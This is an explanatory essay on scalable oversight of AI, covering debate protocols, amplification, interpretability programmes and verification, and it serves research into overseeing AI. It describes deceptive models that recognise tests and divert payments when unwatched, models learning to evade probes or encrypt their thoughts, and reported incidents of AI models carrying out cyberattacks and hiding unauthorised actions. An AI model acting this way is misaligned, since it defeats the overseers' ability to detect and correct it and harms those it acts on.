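Suppose a debate has six statements after the opening answer, and the speaker has ten possible statements to choose from each time. The debate could then go a million (10⁶) different ways. If each statement takes a minute to read, reading the whole tree of possible statements would take more than two years, while reading the path the debaters actually follow would take six minutes.

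One path can stand for the whole tree because each debater chooses the branches that are worst for the other. Suppose B speaks first and A last, so that each has three turns. To prove that A's answer survives every attack, A would have to show the judge a good reply to each of B's ten possible statements on each of those three turns, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 endings. In a debate, B picks the most damaging of these lines. If A survives it, A would also have survived the other 999, provided B knew which line was the most damaging. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, similarly told Filan (2021) that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the other side raised all the relevant criticisms.

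Debates take place mainly during training. Once an AI has learned that flawed contracts lose debates, it can write contracts without a debate over each one. People don't have to judge every training debate either, because a model can learn to predict their verdicts. Irving and colleagues expect predicting verdicts to be easier than debating, so the predictor can be weaker than the debaters.

### Why a rival reveals more than an explanation

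An AI that explains its own work may lose reward by being candid, as the plagiarist in Christiano's library example would. Debate instead rewards a second AI, B, for exposing what the first AI, A, hides. When A plagiarizes, B names the book, the judge compares the two passages, and B wins. If A expects this, it does better to write an original essay.

B can do this only if it knows what A knows. A copy of A has learned from the same library, but it may not know what A did on this occasion. In the oracle model, for instance, it would not know which x A had picked. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations. If B can find x among A's computations, it can tell the judge, who then needs only one query to confirm that O(x) is the string A submitted. Irving and colleagues think shared activations would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not always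 to refute. An ordinary explanation gives the judge neither advantage, because A decides what goes into it.

The game has to be zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses, so neither has a reason to help the other hide anything. If the game rewarded both debaters when both were honest, they might instead agree on the same plausible falsehood, because the judge has no independent measure of honesty.

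Debaters also choose their own answers, and may both give the same one, so no one is assigned to defend a falsehood. A debater can say that a question is too hard to settle, but has to defend that claim against the other side, because otherwise pleading ignorance would be a safe answer to every question.

Barnes described to Filan how debate might expose a dangerous plan. One copy of a model proposes the plan and says it will have good consequences. Another copy, acting as critic, says the real reason for the plan is that it would give the model a great deal of power. If the critic can support this claim, the judge rejects the plan and training discourages others like it. If the critic can't, and the plan otherwise looks good, the judge accepts it. This is the most hopeful version of the reduced form of informed oversight, because the judge learns why the model proposed the plan without having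 to examine the model's internals.

### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the power is two, a question twice as long takes four times the work. Exponential work can double with every symbol added to the question, and soon exceeds what any computer could do.

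If an AI answers question q with x, and a rival may raise one objection, y, then x is the right kind of answer when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is an answer x that the judge accepts whatever objection y the rival raises. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀), which allows the game to settle harder questions.

| Procedure | What the judge does | Questions it can settle |
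|---|---|---|
| No AI help | Works out the answer | P |
| Human ratings | Checks an answer | NP |
| One critique | Checks an answer against the best objection | Σ₂P |
| Debate | Checks the end of one line of argument | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One such question is which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. According to the theorem, a debate on any question in PSPACE can be judged in polynomial time and will always reach the right answer if the debaters are perfect.

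Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Suppose A claims that there are 82,026. A must then say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635, but A's two counts have to add up to 82,026, so at least one is false. B points to a false count, A divides that half in two, and they continue. After 20 divisions, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one test, while an unaided judge would have had to test about a million numbers. If A had told the truth, B would have had no false count to attack.

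The theorem assumes a judge that makes no mistakes within its limits and debaters that have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the prime example, B must know the correct count for any part of the range, and for large numbers even the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes exponential time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols that require much less of the honest side.

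Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. It gives a reason to think that a weak judge need not limit what debate can achieve, but it can't show that people judge well enough or that training will produce good play. They also rely on their central claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and only experiments can show where that holds.

### Cross-examination

A dishonest debater can avoid refutation by keeping its claims ambiguous. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give an example from physics in *Writeup*, a report on research from 2019. An iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub. A debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

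"The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but this doesn't mean total displacement has risen, so the water need not spill over. The ice and air together don't displace more water. Neither reading supports the whole argument, and the debater uses whichever one the opponent isn't attacking. The opponent could explain the trick, but a judge with little time and no knowledge of physics may not follow.

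The remedy is to question a saved copy of the debater from the moment it made the claim, which is easy with an AI but impossible with a human. The copy doesn't know which attack came later, so it can't tailor its answer to evade that attack. If copies consistently say that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they consistently include the air, the opponent attacks the claim about displacement. If they disagree with one another, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

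In the complexity analogy, cross-examination raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. The judge could never read such a proof. But if separate copies of a debater must agree about every line, the debater is in effect committed to one complete proof, and the judge can check a small part of it. Barnes and colleagues thought a sufficiently evasive debater might still get around this. Cross-examination also doesn't help when neither debater can locate the false step in an argument, which is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

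### Dividing the question

Iterated amplification has the same aim but does not use an opposing AI. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer them, and the person combines the answers.

The ideal version is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In Christiano's 2016 description, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting copies of himself, who consult further copies, and so on. To check the 3,000-page contract, he might ask one copy about the payment terms and another whether the buyer can really cancel. The second copy might ask a third to find every definition of "late". Christiano offered HCH as his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", and it gives one concrete meaning to the unlimited reflection in DeepMind's standard.

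Nobody can build an endless tree of Hughs, but Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, showed how to train a model to approximate one. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) has a convenient notation for this, in which Amp(M) is a person answering a question with the help of model M. Training goes as follows:

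1. M starts with random answers, so Amp(M) is no better than the person alone.
2. M learns to imitate the person's answers to easy questions.
3. The person can now leave the easy questions to M and answer slightly harder ones.
4. M learns to imitate those answers too, and the process repeats.

If the person asks ten subquestions each time and M imitates perfectly, M does the work of one person after the first round, 11 after the second and 111 after the third. After the seventh, it does the work of 1,111,111 people.

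Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computational tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program divided the questions in place of a person, so the experiment didn't test whether people can divide up real problems.

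The finished model doesn't have to follow the tree. It may find a shortcut and answer in one step, which is faster but makes oversight harder. Someone could understand every subquestion in the tree and still not know how the model arrived at its answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* includes a version in which Amp(M) also checks M during training.

HCH also limits what the method can achieve, as Saunders explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. The limit is lower still if each person sees only short inputs. Christiano suggested this restriction as a precaution against manipulation, which could spread from one person to the rest of the tree. He guessed that a person who might see any of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe, and that one who might see any of 10³⁰ probably would not. Saunders calculated that these numbers correspond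 to 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. With inputs that short, people could make little use of their expertise, as when an experienced lawyer sees a contract only ten words at a time.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes dividing up the evaluation instead of the task. In its method, recursive reward modelling, people train a simple assistant with ordinary feedback. The assistant then helps them judge a more capable system, which helps them judge the next. To train an AI to write fantasy novels, a person might judge its work with the help of assistants that summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar, all of which are easier than writing a novel.

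The division of the evaluation has to cover everything that matters. If assistants check a contract's prices, deadlines and penalties but nobody checks which country's courts will hear disputes, the AI may write that clause in any way that helps its score elsewhere. Leike and colleagues suggest that one AI could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for what that division leaves out. They leave open whether one assistant's small errors would grow as it helps train the next.

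Irving and colleagues consider debate and amplification nearly equivalent in theory, because both explore a tree of questions too large for a person to read. In practice, amplification relies on a person to find the weak point by asking how the contract defines "late", whereas in debate B has learned to look for such things. Debate can also be much shorter. Suppose someone wants the best of 1,024 holiday destinations and can compare only two at a time. Amplification needs ten levels of comparisons, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In a debate, A names a destination and B wins by naming a better one, so A has to start with the best.

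### Debate or better generalisation

Another approach is to accept that human feedback is flawed and try to get good behaviour from it anyway. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's judgments, and researchers adjust the model's design or training so that it generalises from them as intended. Suppose a law student who labels contracts as good or bad judges short ones reliably but misses flaws in long ones. The researchers hope a model trained on these labels will learn what makes a contract good and apply it to the long contracts too. But the model could instead learn to predict what the student would say, which fits the labels better because it reproduces the student's mistakes.

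DeepMind prefers debate because nobody yet has a good theory of how to make a model generalise as intended. Researchers can prove theorems about a debate protocol before superhuman AI exists and test parts of it on current language models. DeepMind therefore expects to make more progress on improving feedback than on controlling what models learn from poor feedback.

This is a reasonable bet, but debate still relies partly on generalisation. The AI must write contracts just as honestly when they won't be debated, and any model that predicts the judge's verdicts must stay accurate as the arguments change.

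### Reasons that nobody can put into words

Critiques, debate and cross-examination all bring out reasons by having an AI state them. DeepMind acknowledges that some reasons may be impossible to state briefly. A model may have learned a statistical pattern from a huge amount of data, or a concept that ordinary language has no phrase for. The ideal judge in DeepMind's standard would understand these reasons too. DeepMind says amplified oversight should take them into account, but doesn't say how.

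Suppose an AI advises against a clause because contracts with similar wording have often ended in court. Barnes told Filan that debate handles this sort of knowledge badly, or at least very inefficiently. If a debater says a rule of thumb worked on all its training data, the judge can't check the claim without going through the data, and can't do that for every such claim.

Debaters can get around this for simple statistics. If they disagree about how many of 1,048,576 contracts ended in court, they can repeatedly halve the collection, as with the primes, and reach a single contract in 20 steps. But the judge has to understand how they divide the collection, and the debaters have to know the count for each part. An intuition about wording may not break down into counts, even if it is usually right.

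As with the actions that Christiano and Dai discussed, rejecting every claim of this kind wastes useful knowledge, while accepting them on trust lets a dishonest debater present anything as intuition. Similarly, a debate could fail to reveal the bias in the loan model described earlier, because the component that lowers some applicants' scores may not correspond to anything either copy can say. The opposing copy could still show the judge two applications that received different scores but differ only in the applicant's name, but it would first have to suspect that names mattered.

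## Complete or partial understanding of a model's internals: the rival views

If debate fails to expose a hidden bias like the loan model's, mechanistic interpretability researchers may still find it inside the network. They disagree about whether they need to understand the whole model or only the parts relevant to the problem. It may also be possible to check only the model's answers, without examining its internals.

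### Why look inside

Suppose two models manage a company's payments, and both process 10,000 test invoices correctly. The first follows the company's rules, while the second has recognised the test and would divert money if nobody were checking. More tests of the same kind won't distinguish them, because the second model will pass those too. But unlike the first, the second model has to estimate whether anyone is watching and use that estimate to decide where to send the money.

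A misaligned model may deliberately behave as testers expect an aligned one to. DeepMind argues for examining a model's internals because the algorithms behind honest and deceptive behaviour should still differ.

Honest and deceptive models may be hard to tell apart, because an honest model can also detect that it is being tested, even if it does nothing with the information. An investigator who finds the concept "this is a test" inside a model still has to work out what, if anything, the model uses it for.

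In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known public appeal for this kind of research. He argued that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can still influence the order in which things get built. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI models to arrive before the models become overwhelmingly powerful, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. That goal falls short of complete understanding. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing what every cell in the body does, but a scan of a model, like a medical scan, could also miss problems.

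### Listing every feature

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, hoped researchers could go further than scanning a model. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things, a problem called superposition. If researchers could overcome it and separate the concepts, usually called features, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) suggests they could in principle list them all.

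Enumerative safety is the proposal to use such a list to show that a model is safe. The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers break the model down into features.
2. They interpret each feature correctly.
3. They find no dangerous ones.
4. They show that the list leaves nothing out.

If all four steps succeed, the developers can claim that the model will stay safe even in situations unlike any they have tested. Ordinary testing can't support that claim because there are too many possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are only ten pieces long. But one person who spent a minute on each feature in a list of ten million, working day and night, would finish in 19 years, and AI systems could share the work.

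However, the steps are very demanding. If researchers interpret 99.99% of ten million features correctly, they still get 1,000 wrong, and a single dangerous feature among those could invalidate the argument. Step 4 is even harder, because nothing in a method's output shows that it has missed a feature.

Step 3 also works only if each feature is dangerous or harmless by itself. DeepMind points out that an advanced chatbot probably has many concepts about its users' beliefs and how its actions affect them. Both a good teacher and a con artist need such concepts. A model also needs a concept of deception to warn someone about a scam. To tell these uses apart, researchers may have to discover the algorithms, often called circuits, that connect the features, which is a bigger job than listing them. DeepMind called enumerative safety exciting if possible, but in 2025 thought it was probably beyond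 existing techniques.

### Safety cases based on understanding

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that a model is too weak to do serious damage, or that outside safeguards would stop it. In an understanding-based safety case, the developer instead uses knowledge of the model itself to argue that it won't try to do such damage. This kind of argument becomes more valuable as models improve, because developers can't claim that a very capable model is too weak to be dangerous.

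Such a case needs much stronger evidence than most interpretability tools provide. If a probe can read an applicant's ethnicity from the loan model's activations, the information is there, but the model may not be using it. If researchers remove the information and the decisions change, they have causal evidence that it matters. They can still misread the result, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a disabled part. The most convincing method is to trace the calculation through the weights. DeepMind reported in 2025 that nobody had done this beyond toy language models.

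Many other uses require less understanding. An engineer who wants to know why a model failed can benefit from a doubtful hint, because it gives them something to test. A monitor that takes little compute can make mistakes if it passes suspicious cases to a better one. For amplified oversight, DeepMind thought the main help would come from discovering the concepts behind the particular output. The overseer of the factory plan needs to know that the model has represented a polluted river, but can ignore what the same network does when it writes poetry.

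### The ambitious programme

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the aim of complete understanding when others were giving it up. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares such understanding to using a debugger, which lets programmers pause a program and inspect everything it is doing. Without one, programmers often add lines that print a few values as the program runs, and they can build up a misleading picture from the little information each run gives them. With a debugger, they may discover at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects complete understanding to help in a similar way with questions that a model's outside behaviour can't settle, such as whether it is scheming.

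His other argument is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and developers who don't know why an alignment method works can't tell which changes to the model would undermine it. They are like someone who repairs software by toggling settings until it works and has no idea when it will break again. If they understood why the method worked, it would be more likely to keep working, or they might at least see in advance that it would fail.

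Gao has no exact definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. One test is to write an explanation of when each feature is active, use the explanations to predict the activations, and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. If the model still performs as well, the explanations have captured what matters. In a second test, researchers check whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour by altering everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation and seeing whether performance drops.

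These tests are so strict that, according to Gao, every existing technique scored exactly zero on the strongest versions, and researchers had to use weaker ones. He sees this as room for improvement, but a critic could equally see it as a sign of how far away the goal is. Strict tests also create an incentive problem, because a more rigorous explanation of the same simple behaviour may make a less impressive paper than a loose explanation of a new one. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

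Gao proposes that researchers first make a model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, fully interpretable, and then use what they learned to do the same for its larger successor. Methods that could never work directly on a leading model might still reveal patterns that recur in larger networks. He concedes that full understanding might be impossible, but argues that research should include some ambitious projects that may fail.

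One reader replied that the goal of full understanding is either unattainable or not very ambitious. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, it is unattainable, because the model has absorbed more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Even with unlimited time and only the detail relevant to the question, the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer, which brings the rest of the detail back in. A weaker aim would be to find answers that are merely more reliable than those from other methods. The reader saw little reason to call this ambitious, but doubted that it would be easy, since networks contain components that take over from disabled ones and others that push against the correct answer.

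This objection is strong against a complete account that one person must remember, but weaker against Gao's tests, which measure how much of a model's performance an explanation preserves and don't require anyone to remember the whole explanation. But an explanation could preserve nearly all of that performance and still miss a rare, harmful behaviour, so a good score would not by itself support enumerative safety.

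A mathematician asked Gao a related question, whether researchers might cover all the relevant data with separate explanations for each small region, without finding a single explanation that holds throughout. An overseer could then understand how the payments model handles domestic invoices and how it handles foreign ones, but would have to know which explanation, if any, applied to a new type of invoice.

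### The pragmatic programme

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By 2025 he had concluded that models were too complicated and messy for anyone to guarantee, for example, that one was not deceptive. He described the change as a move from a low chance of an "incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a "medium big deal".

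The main difficulty is showing that a model contains no dangerous reasoning. Researchers who find a component that plans to divert payments have learned something important, even if they understand little else about the model. But if they find nothing, they need to know how likely they were to detect such a component. Complete understanding would tell them whether one exists, but partial understanding leaves some of the model unexplained, and a capable model might do its most dangerous reasoning there.

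Nanda proposes using interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several. Suppose a probe misses 20% of a model's attempts to divert money, and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning misses 30%. If their failures are independent, only 6% of attempts get past both. But a model that has learned to conceal its plans might evade both, so the figure could be as high as 20%.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, turned this outlook into a research programme. DeepMind's team would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choosing those where its skills gave it an advantage. It would judge its progress by proxy tasks, which researchers can measure today and which resemble problems they expect later. Researchers could still explore out of curiosity, but only for a limited time, and they would then use a proxy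 task to check whether what they found was useful.

Nanda and colleagues also advise starting with the simplest method, such as asking the model, reading its chain of thought or training a probe, and inventing something more complicated only if that fails. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests of its alignment, so its good behaviour in them proved little. Anthropic's researchers used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations or subtracting it, to suppress this recognition. They could then see how the model behaved without it, and didn't need to explain the rest of the network.

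Some critics think this way of choosing projects will exclude the most valuable ones. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that people can rarely say in advance how a major breakthrough will prove useful. Newton, for example, could not have predicted what mechanics would do for the world. But this argument doesn't help anyone decide which of today's open-ended projects will lead to a similar breakthrough, and most of them presumably won't.

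*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the pragmatic programme makes methods that look inside a model compete with methods that don't and that need far fewer resources. Projects survive only if they beat those other methods on the chosen measure, whether or not anyone understands the model better afterwards. The essay recommends committing either to understanding or to improving the measure. Nanda's team would probably agree that projects are selected this way but deny that it is a fault, since for a safety problem the method that needs fewer resources is better if it works as well.

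The objection that pragmatic methods have a ceiling seems more serious to me than either of these.

A reader of Gao's essay pointed out that many safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then select models that don't show it. If developers penalise the payments model whenever a probe detects deception, they may get an honest model, or one whose deception the probe no longer detects. They can slow the shift towards undetected deception by using the probe only to compare finished models, but choosing between models still creates some pressure towards it. The reader hoped that fuller understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause of the deception.

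Another reader raised the extreme case of a model that encrypts its thoughts, which a partial method could not read. The model would still have to decrypt them to use them, so a complete account of the network would include the key.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long worked towards a complete account, announced that it had also changed direction. It now favours work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

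Written reasoning may be becoming less useful to overseers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, overseers will more urgently need monitors that read activations.

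Another reason is that there are now real incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of the situation prompted it. These questions are narrower than how the whole network works, and investigators need the answers soon.

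Lindsey also reports that a complete account has proved difficult, while work on tools that translate activations into text has progressed well. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, though they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. The team still hopes to explain how models think and generalise from their training, but at several levels of abstraction rather than only by breaking networks into their smallest parts.

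The announcement is evidence against the ambitious programme, since few groups had invested more in it. It is weaker evidence that complete understanding is impossible, because a team facing urgent incidents might postpone a ten-year project it still expected to succeed.

### Checking an answer without understanding the model

A computer-checked proof is correct whatever the motives of the system that wrote it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) try to extend this advantage to a person questioning a language model. They aim for what they call verifiability without transparency, in which the person decides whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or the argument for it, without looking inside the model or asking how it reached the answer.

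The person repeatedly picks something to check, and the model supplies the details. The person accepts the claim if enough checks pass, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out first. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model answers, so questions that merely clear up a point don't count.

For example, suppose a model outputs R as the product of two matrices, P and Q, and all three are tables of 100 rows and 100 columns. Checking R the usual way takes a million multiplications. Instead, a person can choose a random list v of 100 zeros and ones and test whether P(Qv) = Rv, which takes at most 30,000. If R is wrong, this test detects the error at least half the time.

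Zhang and colleagues allow for human error. If the person carries out 2% of the checks incorrectly, a false claim passes each check with a probability of at most 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52. If the model also gives an adequate answer 99% of the time when the claim is true, a true claim passes each check with a probability of at least 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.97.

| Checks required | Chance of accepting a false claim (at most) | Chance of accepting a true claim (at least) |
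|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 55% |

Requiring more checks leads a person to accept fewer false claims but also to reject more true ones. Someone who wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones must require five, six or seven checks. If they want to accept 90% of true claims, no number of checks meets both targets. A tired person makes more mistakes, which further narrows the range of workable numbers.

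The saving in effort also depends on how widely an error spreads. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who checks a conference schedule against randomly chosen requirements. If 100 of 1,000 requirements conflict with the schedule, 29 random checks have about a 95% chance of exposing the problem. If only one does, the organiser needs about 3,000 random checks for the same confidence and would do better to check the whole list.

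Nobody has yet tested the scheme on people. In simulations where a second language model did the checking, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

For an overseer worried about misalignment, the method's biggest limitation is that it verifies only the stated claim. A schedule, for example, can be free of conflicts and still put every talk by the organiser's rivals at eight in the morning. The claim must also be definitely true or false, which excludes many judgments about whether a plan is wise. Some properties have no practical check, as with the strings in Christiano's oracle model, so the overseer would still need to know how the AI produced its output.

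### What divides the views

The three approaches would count different things as success:

| Approach | Success | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete understanding | People can show that a model contains no dangerous computation | Harm from facts the model doesn't know |
| Partial understanding | Tools solve particular safety problems better than simpler methods | Problems nobody thought to look for |
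| Verification | People rarely accept false claims and usually accept true ones | Harm outside the claim |

Only complete understanding would give an overseer everything informed oversight requires. Whether it is feasible depends partly on how neatly networks divide into parts people can understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models already have one main job, and that researchers were wrong to think they had to untangle the neurons first. If so, listing a model's parts is easier than Olah feared, though researchers must still work out what the parts do together.

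Supporters of partial understanding need their tools to keep working on models that have reason to evade them. If each new generation of models learns to defeat the previous generation's probes, researchers will have to replace the probes at least as fast as new generations appear. Supporters of verification need to turn the most important questions into claims that can be reliably checked, which is much easier for mathematics than for a company's long-term strategy.

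The views also differ on how much time is left. One of Gao's readers considered an agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Anthropic's team now plans much of its research over about 18 months at most. AI that speeds up interpretability could make the longer project feasible sooner, but it will also speed up the development of the models that researchers are trying to understand.

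## Would knowing everything the AI knows prevent harm?

Many people in the AI industry think that if interpretability research let an overseer read every fact, plan and habit in a model, the overseer could catch a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares report hearing this argument from a handful of lab leaders in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the argument, an AI that intended to deceive people would have to think, at least once, that deceiving them was useful, and the overseer would notice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people are currently bad at reading an AI's thoughts. Other objections would apply even if people could read them perfectly.

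### Harms the AI never considers

The Hawaii chaff flower died out because people built things near where it grew. The builders probably never thought about it, so a conservationist who could read their minds would have found no plan to destroy it. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), John Wentworth expects an advanced AI to kill people in the same way. It might design a fusion generator or fill the environment with waste heat from its computers, and human deaths would be a side effect it never considered. To raise the alarm, an overseer would have to work out the consequences of a very complicated plan without help from the AI's reasoning.

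Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, replied that people will be watching for an AI that tries to take power. He argued that if they fail to notice, it is probably because the AI worked out how to stop them noticing, and an overseer could find that thought. He also suggested asking the AI every five minutes whether people would be happy with the results of its plan. Wentworth doubted that the AI would need to hide anything. Someone who knows which official makes a decision can ignore protesters who don't know, and he expects a similar gap in knowledge between AI and people. Shlegeris's question would also fail to reveal any effect that people would never notice but would hate if they did.

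Rohin Shah of DeepMind pointed out that an AI running on computers that people control has to avoid many easy plans, such as asking for more resources, because they would reveal its aims. If it avoids them because people would switch it off, it is thinking about deception. If it avoids them out of habit, training must have favoured the habit for some reason, which an overseer might have spotted at the time.

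Leo Gao, also replying to Wentworth, sorted the possible disasters by what the AI knows. Informed oversight handles them differently:

| Harm | What the AI knows | Does full knowledge expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended, for example to avoid shutdown | It plans the harm | Yes |
| A side effect it foresees and ignores | It expects the harm | Yes |
| A side effect it could have foreseen | It has the facts but never draws the conclusion | Only if the overseer draws the conclusion |
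| A side effect it could not have foreseen | Nothing relevant | No |

DeepMind treats harms that the AI didn't know about as mistakes. Besides the staged deployment and safety checks mentioned earlier, it would keep AI away from decisions with extreme stakes. It expects more capable systems to make fewer mistakes, and considers severe harm from a mistake implausible except in war or the development of new technology. Wentworth's fusion generator is an example of new technology.

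Greater capability may not help with the third row of the table. One reader argued that a superhuman AI would keep track of anything as important as human extinction. Wentworth's whole reply was "lazy data structures", which compute a value only when something needs it. An AI that has no use for knowing what happens to people might never work it out. Checking each action before it takes effect doesn't avoid the problem, because the checker must predict the same consequences.

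DeepMind's answer partly saves the principle by definition, since informed oversight is meant to rule out misalignment, and a harm the AI couldn't have foreseen doesn't count as misalignment. The chaff flower case is different. If an AI transforms the environment without ever considering the people in it, then people don't count in its goals or habits, which its designers would not endorse. An overseer who read the whole decision could notice that the AI never considered people and reject the plan. DeepMind's broad definition of knowledge, which covers whatever the AI could in principle predict, also makes such cases misalignment. But the overseer must then draw conclusions that the AI never drew, which is much harder than reading its thoughts.

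### Whether the overseer judges correctly

An overseer who knows everything the AI knows can still approve of the wrong thing. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that an AI trained on their ratings learns those errors.

Random errors are much less of a problem. Suppose raters score reports out of 10, and each score is typically 2 points too high or too low. The average of 10,000 ratings would be off by only about 0.02. But if raters also add half a point whenever a report sounds confident, the average for confident reports will still be half a point too high, and training will teach the AI to sound confident. Raters do have such biases. For example, they tend to reward answers that agree with them, and the people who checked Gemini's sentences with an AI assistant relied too much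 on its verdicts.

Full knowledge would correct some of these errors but not others. An overseer who could see that the model sounded confident only because confident answers scored well would discount the tone. But in one of DeepMind's scenarios, an AI gives every neighbourhood of a new city the same layout, fabricates polls in favour of the plan and hides complaints. It believes people would agree with it if they knew better. An overseer who shared that belief could know about the fake polls and still approve the plan.

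DeepMind's ideal judge would reflect without limit, which might correct such a lapse. But real people reflect using information and arguments that increasingly come from AI. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, describes this as a feedback problem. If the user's future self judges an AI, the AI can win approval either by improving the world or by influencing what that future self will think. One ARC researcher calls telling these apart a real technical problem, and thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is choosing what to align an AI to.

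People may still disagree after long reflection. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that human preferences are the right target for alignment, since some humans are sadists. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises a proof for the 2026 AAAI conference that aligning an AI to "all human values" is intractable, even in the best case.

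The best reply is that the overseer doesn't need to settle all of ethics. People who disagree about how to lay out a city can mostly agree that the AI shouldn't fake the polls. According to the same summary, a companion paper describes a narrow set of objectives to which the impossibility result doesn't apply, including corrigibility, which roughly means letting people correct the system or shut it down. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* similarly adopts Christiano's idea of "acceptable" behaviour, which allows honest mistakes and even doing nothing useful, but could exclude deception.

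This greatly lowers the standard of judgment, but somebody still chooses that standard. DeepMind defines an AI as misaligned if it acts for reasons its designers would reject. If the designers of a surveillance system approve of persecuting a minority, an AI that does so for them is aligned under this definition, and informed oversight won't stop it.

### Honest arguments with a second purpose

Correct endorsement also depends on what the overseer endorses. In a debate, the judge rules on a claim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what else a debater can do while winning with accurate arguments. Suppose a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. Many true arguments would win the debate, so the debater can choose those that also suggest neglected maintenance caused the damage, which nobody has asked about.

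Holland and colleagues write the debater's aims as

U = Φ + λΨ

where Φ is success at the task, such as winning, Ψ measures the hidden aim, and λ is how much the debater cares about the hidden aim. The danger comes from strategies that keep Φ above the required level and use whatever freedom remains to increase Ψ. If only one argument could win, there would be no such freedom.

They apply the model to the efficient debate protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. The debate is about a long computation with T steps, some of which depend on chance or human judgment:

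1. At each step, debater A reports the probability that the next bit of the computation is a 1.
2. Debater B either accepts the number or challenges it.
3. If B accepts, the debaters jointly draw a random number, which sets the bit according to A's reported probability.
4. If B challenges, the judge samples that step repeatedly. A loses if its report is off by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise wins.
5. If B never challenges, the last bit is the verdict.

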